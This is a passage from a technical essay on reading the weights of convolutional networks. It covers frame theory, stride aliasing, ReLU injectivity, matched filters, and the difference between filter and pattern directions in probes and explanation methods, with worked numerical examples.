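
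Farag proposes reversing the design procedure to explain trained kernels by their behaviour in time and frequency. This always produces an answer, because even a random kernel has a frequency response. The response describes exactly how the linear part of the layer affects each frequency, but a peak in it does not show that training selected that frequency for a reason. The kernels that training selects depend on the task. Verma (2023), in *Neural Architectures Learning Fourier Transforms, Signal Processing and Much More*, trained similar networks on two sound tasks. Their first layers learned different kernels, and neither set matched the Fourier atoms.

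## What a whole layer of inner products keeps and what it loses

A single coefficient determines one coordinate of a signal. Whether all of a layer's coefficients together determine the whole signal depends on the family of atoms, and frame theory gives an exact test for the linear part of a layer. Frames are redundant signal representations, which Kovačević and Chebira (2008) survey in *An Introduction to Frames*. The theory applies to any filter bank (*Frame Theory for Signal Processing in Psychoacoustics*, 2016). A filter bank is a set of kernels applied to the same signal, possibly keeping only every nth output, so the linear part of a convolutional layer is one.

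### Frame bounds, analysis and synthesis

Take M atoms g₁, …, g_M for signals of N samples. Analysis is the step from the signal to its coefficients cᵢ = ⟨x, gᵢ⟩. Synthesis is the step back, which adds up some family of vectors weighted by the coefficients. The atoms form a frame if there are positive numbers A and B such that

A‖x‖² ≤ Σᵢ |⟨x, gᵢ⟩|² ≤ B‖x‖²

for every signal x. From here on, A and B stand for the tightest such numbers, the frame bounds. If A is zero, some nonzero signal has only zero coefficients, and adding it to any input leaves the coefficients unchanged. If A is positive, different signals always have different coefficients. The ratio B/A, the condition number, measures how unevenly the layer treats signals of equal energy. In a tight frame A equals B, and the energy of the coefficients is always A times the energy of the signal. An orthonormal basis is a tight frame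 with A = 1.

To rebuild the signal, Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, start from the frame operator, which is analysis followed by synthesis with the same atoms:

Sx = Σᵢ ⟨x, gᵢ⟩ gᵢ.

Its smallest and largest eigenvalues are A and B. When A is positive, S has an inverse, and applying the inverse to both sides gives

x = Σᵢ ⟨x, gᵢ⟩ S⁻¹gᵢ.

The vectors S⁻¹gᵢ make up the canonical dual frame. For the atoms (1, 1) and (0, 1) from the first section, S has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the dual atoms are (1, 0) and (−1, 1). These are the vectors we used to rebuild (2, 3) from the coefficients 5 and 3. The eigenvalues of S are about 0.38 and 2.62, so the coefficient energies of two signals with equal energy can differ by a factor of almost seven.

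The atom (1, 1) determines what the coefficient measures, and its dual atom (1, 0) is what the signal gains when that coefficient rises by one and the other stays the same. An atom and its dual always point the same way in a tight frame, but in other frames they can point in different directions, as they do here. A weight vector therefore may not show what carries the quantity it measures in the data.

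Some networks learn the analysis and synthesis filters separately. *Filterbank design for end-to-end speech separation* (2019) describes systems that separate the voices in a recording. An encoder convolves the sound with analysis filters, the middle of the network estimates a version of the encoder's output for each speaker, and a decoder uses synthesis filters to turn each version back into sound. This design does not require the decoder's filters to be a dual of the encoder's.

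### Why overlapping coefficients are not separate amounts

Haider, Ehler and Balazs use as an example three unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

(0, 1), (−√3/2, −1/2) and (√3/2, −1/2).

Three unit vectors in the plane, 120° apart, form a tight frame with A = 3/2. The signal (0, 1) equals the first vector, yet its coefficients are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Dividing the squared coefficients by 3/2 gives the correct total energy of 1 but assigns a third of it to the other two vectors, which aren't needed to represent the signal.

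The Gram matrix accounts for this. Its entry in row i and column j is ⟨gⱼ, gᵢ⟩, the overlap of two atoms. If the signal is a mixture a₁g₁ + … + a_M g_M, then

cᵢ = aᵢ‖gᵢ‖² + Σ_{j≠i} aⱼ⟨gⱼ, gᵢ⟩.

Each coefficient contains its own atom's amount plus a contribution from every other atom that overlaps with that atom. The coefficients equal the amounts only if the atoms are orthonormal. In a redundant family, the amounts are not unique. The three vectors above add up to zero, so the amounts (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 2) produce the same signal. A spectrogram with overlapping windows is also redundant, and one short tone spreads over several neighbouring coefficients. Treating these as separate events counts the tone several times.

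The same calculation appears in research on superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) splits the reconstruction of a feature into a signal and an interference term from the other features' directions. When features are rare and nearly uncorrelated, the interference behaves like noise, and a nonlinearity such as the ReLU has to filter it out. When features are correlated, the interference can reinforce the signal.

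The smallest overlaps come from equiangular tight frames, in which all vectors have norm 1 and every pair overlaps by the same amount. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) puts this overlap at about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.044 for d = 512. The three vectors in the plane are a small example with overlap 1/2. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves that features in toy models of superposition organise into tight frames once they use up the layer's capacity. One can also compute the frame operator of any trained weight matrix, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the matrix's vectors form a tight frame.

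### A layer on eight samples

The atoms of a convolutional layer are shifted copies of its kernels. With a stride of 1 and a circular signal, Parseval's identity gives the output energy of a kernel h as

Σₘ |y[m]|² = (1/N) Σ_k |ĥ[k]|² |X[k]|²,

where |ĥ[k]| is the gain at frequency k. For several kernels the squared gains add up, and A and B are the smallest and largest values of the sum over all frequencies.

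The kernel (1, 0, −1) on eight samples has the squared gains

0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 2, 4, 2

for k = 0 to 7. The smallest is zero, so this layer is not a frame. Adding a constant or the fastest alternation to a signal makes no difference to the output. The layer returns eight numbers for eight samples, but they carry only six dimensions of the input.

A second kernel, (1, 0, 1), has the squared gains 4, 2, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 2, which are large where the others are small. The two sets add up to 4 at every frequency. The pair is therefore a tight frame with A = B = 4, and the frame operator multiplies every signal by 4. Synthesis consists of applying the transposed layer and dividing by 4. If y is the output of (1, 0, −1) and v the output of (1, 0, 1), this means

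x[n] = ¼ (y[n] − y[n − 2] + v[n] + v[n − 2]).

For the signal z = (1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the outputs are y = (2, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0), as before, and v = (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Their energies, 6 and 2, sum to four times the energy of z. The formula gives ¼(2 + 1 + 0 + 1) = 1 for sample 0 and ¼(−1 − 2 − 1 + 0) = −1 for sample 2, which match z.

With sixteen coefficients for eight samples, there are also other ways to rebuild x. Since y[n] = x[n] − x[n + 2] and v[n] = x[n] + x[n + 2], the average of y[n] and v[n] is x[n]. This formula and the canonical one are both exact, but they correspond to different dual frames. *Cross Frame Potential* (2022) notes that a frame can have many duals and that the canonical one has a minimisation property. If each coefficient carries independent noise of variance 1, the noise in the rebuilt sample has variance 1/2 with the average and 1/4 with the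 canonical formula.

### What a stride does

With a stride of 2, each of the same two kernels produces four outputs, at positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, so the layer returns eight numbers for eight samples. But both kernels have their nonzero weights two places apart, so those numbers represent the four even samples twice and don't depend on the odd samples. Shifting z by one place turns all eight outputs into zeros.

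The loss is a case of aliasing, since sinusoids with frequencies k and k + 4 differ only at the odd samples. *Walrus* (2025), a paper on a model that simulates fluids and other continuous media, writes out the general formula. If a stride of P reduces N samples to M = N/P outputs, then, up to a constant factor,

ŷ[k] = ĝ[k] û[k] + Σ_{j=1}^{P−1} ĝ[k + jM] û[k + jM],

where u is the input, g the kernel and y the output. The first term is the filtered signal. The sum contains the P − 1 other frequencies that land on the same output frequency.

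Stride has this effect on other operations too. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of max pooling in pairs with a stride of 2. The signal 0, 1, 2, 3, … produces the output 1, 3, 5, …. If the signal moves by one sample, the output becomes 2, 4, 6, …, which is not a shifted copy of the original.

Aliasing in individual channels does not always lose information. The filters (1, 1) and (1, −1), again with a stride of 2, are an example. Each output channel still mixes frequencies, but half the sum and half the difference of the two outputs recover both samples of each pair. Both frame bounds are 2. This is the first stage of the Haar transform, and its squared gains add up to 4 at every frequency, as do those of the earlier filters that lose the odd samples. With a stride greater than 1, a flat sum of squared gains therefore does not guarantee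 that the input can be recovered.

Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, supply the missing condition. For kernels w₁, …, w_M and a stride d they define the aliasing terms

Gₙ[k] = (1/d) Σⱼ ŵⱼ[k] ŵⱼ*[k − nN/d], for n = 0, …, d − 1,

where the star marks conjugation. G₀ is the sum of the squared gains divided by the stride. Each other term measures how strongly the kernels respond, in step, to two frequencies that the stride folds together. The frame bounds then lie between the smallest value of G₀ − Σ|Gₙ| and the largest value of G₀ + Σ|Gₙ|, where the sums run over n ≥ 1. For (1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 1) with a stride of 2, G₀ and G₁ are both 2 at every frequency, so the limits are 0 and 4, which are also the actual bounds. For (1, 1) and (1, −1), G₀ is 2 and the two contributions to G₁ cancel. A layer is a tight frame exactly when G₀ is constant and all the other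 terms vanish.

The paper proves that a layer that is tight for signals about twice as long as its kernels is also tight for all longer signals, so tightness needs to be tested at only one length. Pushing a layer toward tightness during training therefore takes little computation, and can be done by adding an aliasing penalty to the training objective. For 256 kernels of 64 weights with a stride of 2, computing the penalty was about 32 times as fast as the usual method, which measures how far the frame operator is from the identity. Starting from random kernels, both methods reached a condition number within about 10⁻⁷ of 1. These tests optimised layers in isolation, so they don't show whether a large network trained with the penalty would perform better.

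A layer with C input channels reduces to the single-channel case. The paper interleaves the channels into one long signal, taking one sample from each in turn. The layer then has the same frame bounds as a single-channel layer whose kernels and stride are C times as long. For example, a layer with 32 input channels, kernels of 8 weights and a stride of 2 corresponds to a single-channel layer with kernels of 256 weights and a stride of 64. It needs at least 64 kernels to keep all of its input. With fewer, it loses part of the input, and the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, which the frame operator shares, describe how evenly it scales the rest.

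### Random, learned and designed filter banks

Training usually starts from random weights. *Aliasing in Convnets* shows that a layer of M random kernels of length L_K and stride d preserves energy on average if the weights have variance d/(M L_K). (The paper's formula has an extra factor of the signal length because of how it scales the Fourier transform.) If d divides L_K, the aliasing terms at each frequency then have a variance between 1/M and 2/M. With 256 kernels, the variance is less than 0.01.

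That sounds reassuring, but A and B depend on the worst frequency, not on a typical one, and longer kernels give the gains more room to vary between frequencies. In *Instabilities in Convnets for Raw Audio*, Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2023) analysed random layers with a stride of 1 and found that A and B drift apart as the kernels grow. For J kernels of length T, their approximate formula for the condition number is

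(1 + 2√(log T / J)) / (1 − 2√(log T / J)).

The estimated condition number is about 11 for 40 kernels of 1,024 weights and about 2 for 256 such kernels. The number of kernels has to grow with the logarithm of their length to keep the condition number steady.

The output energy varies from one random draw of the kernels to the next, and the size of this variation also depends on the signal. If 40 random kernels of 1,024 weights preserve energy on average, the standard deviation of the output energy is 0.7% of the input energy for a single click and 22% for a constant signal. Periodic sounds, such as vowels and held notes, also give more variation than clicks. In simulations with real recordings, the output energy varied most for a flute note, less for speech and least for a snare drum.

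This may help explain why networks that learn their own audio filters have often performed disappointingly. The 2023 paper cites results on TIMIT, a speech dataset, where a network with learned filters misidentified 29.2% of phones (speech sounds), compared with 17.8% for one given a mel spectrogram, whose frequency bands follow human pitch perception. Setting the first layer's weights to a mel filter bank brought the error to 18.3%, and training them further brought it to 17.8%. The starting point mattered, but mel filters differ from random ones in much more than stability. The paper reports preliminary experiments in which training did not compensate for the instability, but identifies this as a question for further work.

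One can also design the filters to be stable from the start. In *ISAC*, Haider, Perfler and colleagues (2025) built a filter bank of windowed sinusoids whose frequencies and bandwidths follow a model of human hearing. In this model the bandwidth is 24.7 Hz plus about a ninth of the frequency, or roughly 133 Hz at 1,000 Hz. Narrow bands at low frequencies would need very long kernels, so the user sets a maximum length. The filters that would need longer kernels all get the maximum length and are equally spaced in frequency. ISAC is a short-time Fourier transform at low frequencies, and at higher frequencies its filters are shorter and broader, more like wavelets.

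The filter bank's condition number never exceeded 1.08 with 40 to 512 kernels of 8 to 512 samples and strides between 1 and 6. It reached 1.49 with only 16 kernels at the longest length. The canonical dual of such a filter bank generally has longer kernels than the original, which is inconvenient in a network. The ISAC team therefore trained a synthesis filter bank with the same kernel length as the original and reached a reconstruction error of about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

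Some speech networks learn filters much shorter than the designed filters used in time-frequency analysis. Designed time-frequency kernels for audio usually last 10 to 100 milliseconds, or 480 to 4,800 samples at 48,000 samples per second (the ISAC paper gives 48 for the lower figure). Conv-TasNet, a speech separation network, by default learns kernels of 16 samples, and the speech models wav2vec and WavLM use kernels of 2 to 10 samples. At 16,000 samples per second, 16 samples last one millisecond, which spaces the Fourier frequencies 1,000 Hz apart, so one such kernel cannot separate the harmonics of a voice. A network of this type could separate them only in later layers, which combine many outputs. Comparing its first layer with a spectrogram would therefore be misleading, even though both take inner products with short stretches of sound.

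### What the ReLU and later layers change

Frame bounds determine what the linear part of a layer preserves. The ReLU then sets some coefficients to zero, and which ones depends on the input. Haider, Ehler and Balazs show that a ReLU layer maps distinct inputs from the whole space to distinct outputs exactly when, for every input, the active atoms form a frame. The rebuilding formula then still works after removing the biases from the outputs and using a dual of the active atoms.

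For their three vectors in the plane, the bias affects which signals the layer can distinguish. With zero bias, the signals (1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, √3/2) both produce the output (0.87, 0, 0). With a bias of 1/2 on every unit, the outputs are (1.37, 0, 0.5) and (1.37, 0.5, 0). This bias keeps all signals of norm at most 1 distinct. No choice of biases keeps all signals in the plane distinct, because a ReLU layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs to do that over the whole space.

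The first layer of the 2012 image classifier from the first section falls just short of this. It turns 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers into 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400, a ratio of 1.93, so some pairs of different inputs must share an output. Those pairs may not be photographs, because the theorem allows the inputs to be any lists of real numbers, including numbers too large to be pixel values.

Twice as many outputs as inputs are enough to keep all inputs distinct if the layer contains every atom together with its negative, but random weights need far more. For Gaussian weights without biases, Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, proved that as the layer grows, the probability that it keeps all inputs distinct tends to 0 below a certain ratio of output to input dimension and to 1 above it. This threshold is at least 4 and less than 7, and numerical calculations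 put it near 6.698. To keep all inputs distinct, a layer with n-dimensional inputs must have at least n active units for every input. On average half the units are active, so a ratio of 2 is enough for a typical input. The threshold is higher because the layer must also have enough active units for the input that activates the fewest.

Convolution with a stride, followed by a ReLU, can therefore lose information at both steps, and no later layer can restore it. The loss may be harmless or even useful, since a classifier may do better if it ignores overall brightness. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) notes that classifiers often have no path that reconstructs the input, and that aliasing is hard to cancel without one. Training may reduce the aliasing, but only if that improves classification.

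A later layer may also discard information that the first layer preserves. For example, the layer with the kernels (1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 1) and a stride of 1 is a tight frame, so it preserves every signal. But if the second layer gives zero weight to the outputs of (1, 0, 1), the network's output cannot depend on the average of its input.

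## Does a unit respond to the pattern its weights look like?

Frame bounds apply to all the weights of a layer together. When researchers inspect a trained network, they more often plot one unit's weights as an image or a waveform and treat the plot as a picture of the pattern the unit responds to. This works for Tomasi's drumbeat unit because he made the weights a copy of a drumbeat. In most networks the weights come from training, so the practice needs a justification. Matched filter theory, from signal processing, provides one, and its assumptions show where the practice fails.

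### The matched filter

Suppose an input x contains a known pattern p, at some strength s, buried in noise n:

x = s p + n.

Before its bias and ReLU, a unit with weights w computes ⟨x, w⟩ = s⟨p, w⟩ + ⟨n, w⟩. The term with p carries the signal, and the term with n is an error. Assume for now that the noise is white, which means that every entry has mean zero and variance σ² and that different entries are uncorrelated. The error then has variance σ²‖w‖². Dividing the power of the signal term by this variance gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the output:

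s²⟨p, w⟩² / (σ²‖w‖²).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨p, w⟩² is at most ‖p‖²‖w‖², so the ratio cannot exceed s²‖p‖²/σ². It reaches that value only if w is a multiple of the pattern p. Engineers call a unit with such weights a matched filter.

With p = (1, 0, −1), s = 1 and σ² = 1, matched weights give a ratio of 2. The weights (1, 0, 0) give 1, because they miss half the pattern. The weights (1, 1, −1) give 1.33, because the middle weight adds noise but no signal.

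If the pattern's position is unknown, we can slide the weights along the input, as a convolutional layer does, and look for the largest output. *Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified* (Stanković and Mandic, 2021) also interprets the other parts of a convolutional network as steps in this procedure. Max pooling finds the best position, and the final step, choosing the largest output, identifies the pattern.

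As with the transforms, the match covers only the operations, so whether training produces templates is an empirical question.

### Ten average digits

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying CNNs for Images by Matched Filters*, built a network to classify MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. It had one convolutional layer of ten kernels, each 20 × 20 pixels, the size of the whole image. Each kernel was the average of all training images of one digit. These kernels are the matched filters if we treat each handwritten digit as the average image of that digit plus noise. Without any training, the network classified 57% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

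Most errors involved the digit 8. Li and colleagues suggest that the average 8 overlaps strongly with the averages of other digits, which breaks the assumption of independent noise. Differences in norm may also contribute, since comparing inner products favours digits whose average has a large norm.

They then trained the network for 100 passes through the data, and its accuracy rose to 90%. The same network starting from random kernels reached 89%.

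The gain of 33 points shows that average digits, though the obvious templates, are far from the best weights for this task. Training from either starting point gave nearly the same result, so a network does not need to begin with templates to do well. This doesn't show whether the trained kernels are templates, because quite different kernels can classify equally well. For example, a pixel that is blank in every training image has no effect on the error, so plain gradient descent leaves its weight unchanged, and a plotted kernel can still contain some of its random starting values. A more direct test would measure the cosine similarity between the trained kernels and the average digits.

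Starting from average patches gave a larger advantage in a network with two convolutional layers and smaller kernels. This supports using templates as a starting point, but it doesn't show that training leads to them.

### Similarity and size

As Tomasi's clips in the first section showed, an inner product depends on the input's size as well as its similarity to the weights. Even a unit whose weights equal the pattern can therefore respond more strongly to a different input. The template (1, 0) gives 1 on the input (1, 0), a perfect match, and 10 on (10, 10), which points 45 degrees away.

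One way to address this is cosine normalisation, which makes the unit compute the cosine similarity between its input and its weights. The two inputs then score 1 and 0.71. However, the unit now ignores the size of the input. The input (0.01, 0) also scores 1, so a trace of noise that happens to point in the same direction as the weights counts as a perfect match.

B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele proposed in 2022, keep the size but penalise poor alignment. A B-cos unit scales its weights to norm 1 and computes

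⟨x, w⟩ · |cos θ|^(B−1),

where θ is the angle between x and w. Setting B = 1 gives the ordinary inner product. With B = 2, the input (10, 10) scores 7.1 instead of 10, which is still more than the perfect match. Only from B = 8 does the perfect match win, with 1 against 0.88. B-cos units therefore don't remove the effect of size on a single output. Their main effect is on training. For an input of a given norm, a unit whose weights are 45 degrees off reaches 71% of the maximum output with B = 1 but only 50% with B = 2, so a unit that has to produce a large output gains more from turning its weights toward the input.

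Both replies make the template reading truer of networks built in a particular way. Neither is evidence about ordinary networks.

### Noise with structure

White noise is rare in practice. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph vary together, and a recording may contain a steady hum. Let C be the covariance matrix of the noise, whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance between noise entries i and j. The error now has variance ⟨w, Cw⟩, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

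s²⟨p, w⟩² / ⟨w, Cw⟩.

To apply Cauchy–Schwarz again, write u = C^{1/2}w, where C^{1/2} is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. The ratio becomes s²⟨C^{−1/2}p, u⟩² / ‖u‖², which is largest when u is a multiple of C^{−1/2}p. The best weights are therefore

w ∝ C⁻¹p.

For white noise, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, so w is proportional to p, as before. For any other noise, C⁻¹ can make w point in a different direction from p.

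The signals x and z from the earlier sections show how far. Let the pattern be z = (1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), one cycle of a wave followed by silence. Let the noise be white except for a hum at the frequency of x = (1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0), where it has four times as much power as at other frequencies. If the statistics of the noise are the same at every position, multiplying by C is a circular convolution, so C⁻¹ divides each Fourier coefficient of the pattern by the noise power at that frequency. The coefficients of z at k = 2 and k = 6 shrink from 2 to 0.5, and the best weights are

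w = (0.625, 0, −0.625, 0, −0.375, 0, 0.375, 0).

These weights give a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.25, against 0.8 for the weights z. They contain an inverted wave in the second half, where the pattern is silent. That part of the weights measures the hum alone, and the sum subtracts it from the first half. The unit is the best linear detector of a wave that stops halfway through, but someone who plotted the weights would conclude that it detects a wave that flips over there.

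The same thing happens with only two inputs. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, generate data as

x = y (1, 0) + ε (1, 1).

Here y is the quantity of interest, and ε, called the distractor, is a random quantity unrelated to y. The signal appears only in the first input, and the distractor appears equally in both. The weights (1, −1) recover y exactly, since (y + ε) − ε = y. The second weight is as large in magnitude as the first, although the second input alone contains no information about y.

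The distractor fixes the direction of these weights, because they must be orthogonal to (1, 1) and in two dimensions that leaves a single line. The signal only sets their length and sign. If the signal direction were (2, 1) instead of (1, 0), the weights (1, −1) would still give exactly y, because 2 − 1 = 1. If the distractor direction changed to (1, 0.5), the weights would have to become (1, −2). The weights alone therefore do not determine what the signal looks like in the data.

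When the inputs also contain white noise, the best weights fall between the two extremes. If the distractor has variance 4, for example, the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.8) when the white noise on each input has variance 1, and to (1, −0.2) when it has variance 16. Kindermans and colleagues expect both effects to shape the weights of real networks.

The example also shows a drawback of B-cos units. With B = 2 and the weights (1, −1) scaled to norm 1, the output for y = 1 is 0.5 when ε = 0 but 0.22 when ε = 1. The distractor cancels in the inner product but still affects the output by changing the angle between the input and the weights. A single B-cos unit therefore cannot cancel a distractor exactly, although several layers together might.

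### Recovering the pattern from the data

The filter direction is the weight vector that extracts a quantity from the data, and the pattern direction is the direction in which the data change when that quantity changes. In the example from Kindermans and colleagues, the filter direction is (1, −1) and the pattern direction is (1, 0).

Stefan Haufe and colleagues gave a rule in 2014 for getting from one to the other, in work on decoding brain activity. Write the input as x = a y + d, where a is the pattern direction and d is everything uncorrelated with the output y. The covariance of x with y is then a times the variance of y, so

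a = cov(x, y) / var(y).

We find the pattern by multiplying the weights w by D, the covariance matrix of the input x. Since y = ⟨x, w⟩, the product Dw is also the covariance of x with the output y.

Four data points are enough to check this. Let y be 1 or −1 and ε be 2 or −2, in all combinations:

| y | ε | x = (y + ε, ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (3, 2) |
| 1 | −2 | (−1, −2) |
| −1 | 2 | (1, 2) |
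| −1 | −2 | (−3, −2) |

The average product of y and the first input is (3 − 1 − 1 + 3)/4 = 1, and the average product of y and the second input is (2 − 2 − 2 + 2)/4 = 0. Dividing both by the variance of y, which is 1, gives a = (1, 0), the true signal direction.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the rule for several outputs. If the columns of W are the weight vectors, the pattern directions are the columns of DWS⁻¹, where D and S are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs. When a layer has as many independent outputs as inputs, D cancels and the formula gives the dual atoms that rebuild the signal from its coefficients. With fewer outputs, the patterns depend on the data, so the same weights can have different patterns on two datasets.

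Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe the consequences for brain imaging, where researchers train a linear classifier to tell from a scan which stimulus a person saw. The scan consists of voxels, small cubes of brain tissue. A voxel without any information about the stimulus can get a large weight if it shares noise with an informative voxel. An informative voxel can also get a weight of zero if another voxel contains the same information and training penalises the number of nonzero weights. They suggest interpreting only the classifier's accuracy, not its weights. This gives up the map of where the information is, unless one runs a separate classifier on each small region.

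The weights and the pattern describe different things about a unit, and neither is the correct explanation in general. In the two-input example, raising the second input by 1 while holding the first fixed lowers the output by 1, so the unit does depend on the second input. The weights determine exactly how the output responds to such changes. The pattern describes how the inputs move together when y rises in the data. People who ask what a unit detects usually want the pattern, but a plot of the weights shows how the output responds to changes in the inputs.

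### When the two directions agree

The pattern direction is proportional to Dw, so it coincides with the filter direction exactly when w is an eigenvector of the data covariance D. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) states that the directions coincide only when the covariance is isotropic, meaning the same in every direction, but its own formula requires less. If the distractor in the two-input example were (0, 1) instead of (1, 1), the best weights would be (1, 0), the same as the pattern, even if the covariance were far from isotropic, because the distractor would be orthogonal to the signal.

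This condition explains why sinusoids are a special case. When the statistics of the data do not depend on position, the eigenvectors of the covariance are sinusoids, apart from effects at the borders. In the hum example, the best weights for detecting the steady wave x are x itself, because the covariance only multiplies x by 4. So if a unit's weights are a sinusoid over the whole input, they look like the pattern it detects, however the noise power varies with frequency. The weights for a drumbeat, an edge or any other pattern that mixes frequencies match the pattern only if the noise has equal power at all of those frequencies. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so dividing by that power strengthens fine detail in the weights relative to the pattern.

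### A test on a deep network

Kindermans and colleagues tested whether the condition holds in VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers, trained on ImageNet photographs. For each unit, they estimated the part of the input that carries the output y, subtracted it, and checked how well the best linear readout could still recover y from the remainder. The score is 1 minus the correlation between that readout and y, so it is close to 1 if the subtraction removed everything relevant to y.

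They compared four estimates of the signal:

- a random direction, as a baseline;
- the unit's own weight vector;
- a pattern direction from the covariance rule;
- a pair of pattern directions, one for inputs on which the unit is active and one for the rest.

They used a pair because the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so the weights only have to cancel the distractors that occur when the unit is active. They fitted the patterns on half of the training images and the readouts on the other half, and computed the scores on 50,000 other images.

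The weight vectors removed some of the relevant information in the first layer, but in higher layers they did little better than random directions. The pattern directions removed much more throughout the network. The single pattern and the pair performed about equally in the convolutional layers, with one exception, and the pair was best in the fully connected layers.

The patterns had an advantage here because the covariance rule is designed to leave a remainder uncorrelated with y. The weights' poor result is more informative, because they would have scored as well as the single pattern if they had been eigenvectors of the covariance of their inputs. So above the first layer, the weights of a typical VGG-16 unit point in a different direction from the pattern that drives the unit. First-layer kernels, which people plot most often because they are easy to see, are also the safest to read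 as pictures of what their units respond to.

A second experiment tested explanations of the whole network. For each image, the researchers used the signal estimates to score how much every 9 × 9 patch contributed to the predicted class, replaced the highest-scoring patches with their average colour, and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. Confidence fell most slowly when patches were replaced in random order and fastest, by a large margin, when they were ranked using the pair of patterns. The single pattern did worse even than the weight vectors, although it had clearly beaten them in the test on individual units. So a better description of each unit does not guarantee a better explanation of the network, and ignoring the ReLU can undo the gain.

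Several popular methods for visualising what excited a unit have the same problem. Kindermans and colleagues show that DeConvNet and Guided BackProp, which pass a unit's activity backwards through the layers to the image, return the weight vector when the network is linear. In the two-input example, both methods would return (1, −1).

### Inputs that only cancel

Statisticians call an input like the second one in that example a suppressor variable. It improves the prediction by cancelling noise but has no statistical relation to the target. Suppressors are harder to spot in nonlinear models because their influence changes from one data point to the next.

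Gjølbye and colleagues construct a case with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label is the sign of s₁s₂, so x₃ is a suppressor. The best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Many explanation methods approximate a network near one input by a linear function and report that function's weights. For this classifier, the weights are proportional to (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, they are (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor's weight is twice as large in magnitude as that of either informative input.

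Their method, PatternLocal, applies the covariance rule to the linear approximation, using training examples weighted by their closeness to the input. In this example, it gives x₃ an importance of zero. The derivation relies on the correlations between the three inputs, so the neighbourhood must be wide enough to preserve them. In a very small round neighbourhood, the inputs vary equally and almost independently, and the pattern becomes nearly proportional to the weight vector.

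The main test used 64 × 64 images that contained a T- or L-shaped figure in noise, so the correct location of the important pixels was known. In half of the conditions the noise was spatially smooth, which turns background pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods on the two nonlinear tasks. But when the figures were shifted and rotated in smooth noise, it did no better, and sometimes worse, than Sobel and Laplace, two standard edge detectors that don't use the classifier. The detectors did well because the figures had sharp edges, and they failed on example brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges. PatternLocal needs training examples that are near the input and line up with one another, which is usually true of medical scans but not of everyday photographs.

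### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The distinction between filters and patterns matters most in current work on the internal layers of networks. Researchers train a classifier, called a linear probe, on a layer's outputs to predict whether the input contains some concept, such as a plaster in a photograph of skin. Many then use the probe's weight vector, called a concept activation vector, as the direction that represents the concept. This vector is a filter direction. If half of the examples contain the concept, the corresponding pattern direction is half the difference between the layer's average output with the concept and its average output without it.

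Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the probe's direction with the difference of averages on three sets of images in which they controlled the concept. They inserted timestamps into some photographs of melanoma, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated artificial birds with particular parts. They could then find the true direction of the change by comparing a layer's outputs for the same image with and without the concept. The difference of averages was closer to this direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets, although the probes were more accurate at detecting which images contained the concept. Rescaling the layer's outputs before training the probes improved their directions, but not enough to match the difference of averages.

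This result largely follows from the definitions, because the true direction in this test is itself a change in the layer's outputs. It is useful because it shows how large the gap is in a real network, where the two directions need not differ. Pahde and colleagues also point out that a probe's weights depend on the strength of the penalty used in training, whereas a difference of averages has no such setting.

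The choice between the filter direction and the pattern direction matters when someone uses the direction to change the network. In the two-input example, projecting out the filter direction (1, −1) leaves both inputs equal to y/2 + ε, which still contains y. Projecting out the pattern direction (1, 0) leaves only ε. A later layer could therefore still recover a concept after someone has removed the direction of a very accurate probe.

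Fel and colleagues measured this effect on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In their training images, every water bird appeared on water and every land bird on land, so a classifier could use the background instead of the bird. They trained a classifier on features from a fixed image model, DINOv2, and penalized it for depending on the background direction. They then measured its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

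They obtained candidate directions by maximising R²V^γ, where R² is the squared correlation between the projection onto a direction and the background label, and V is the variance of the projection. With γ = 0 this gives a least-squares probe. With γ = 1 the product depends on the direction only through its inner product with the difference of averages, so, again by Cauchy–Schwarz, the maximum is at that difference. As γ grows further, the direction approaches the one in which the data vary most.

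With the least-squares probe, worst-group accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. With the difference of averages, it was above 95% and 94%, respectively. Accuracy stayed high for γ between 1 and 2 and fell beyond that. The nonlinear classifier did best near γ = 1.5, where its accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than with the difference of averages, so the pattern direction is a good choice for this purpose but not always the best one.

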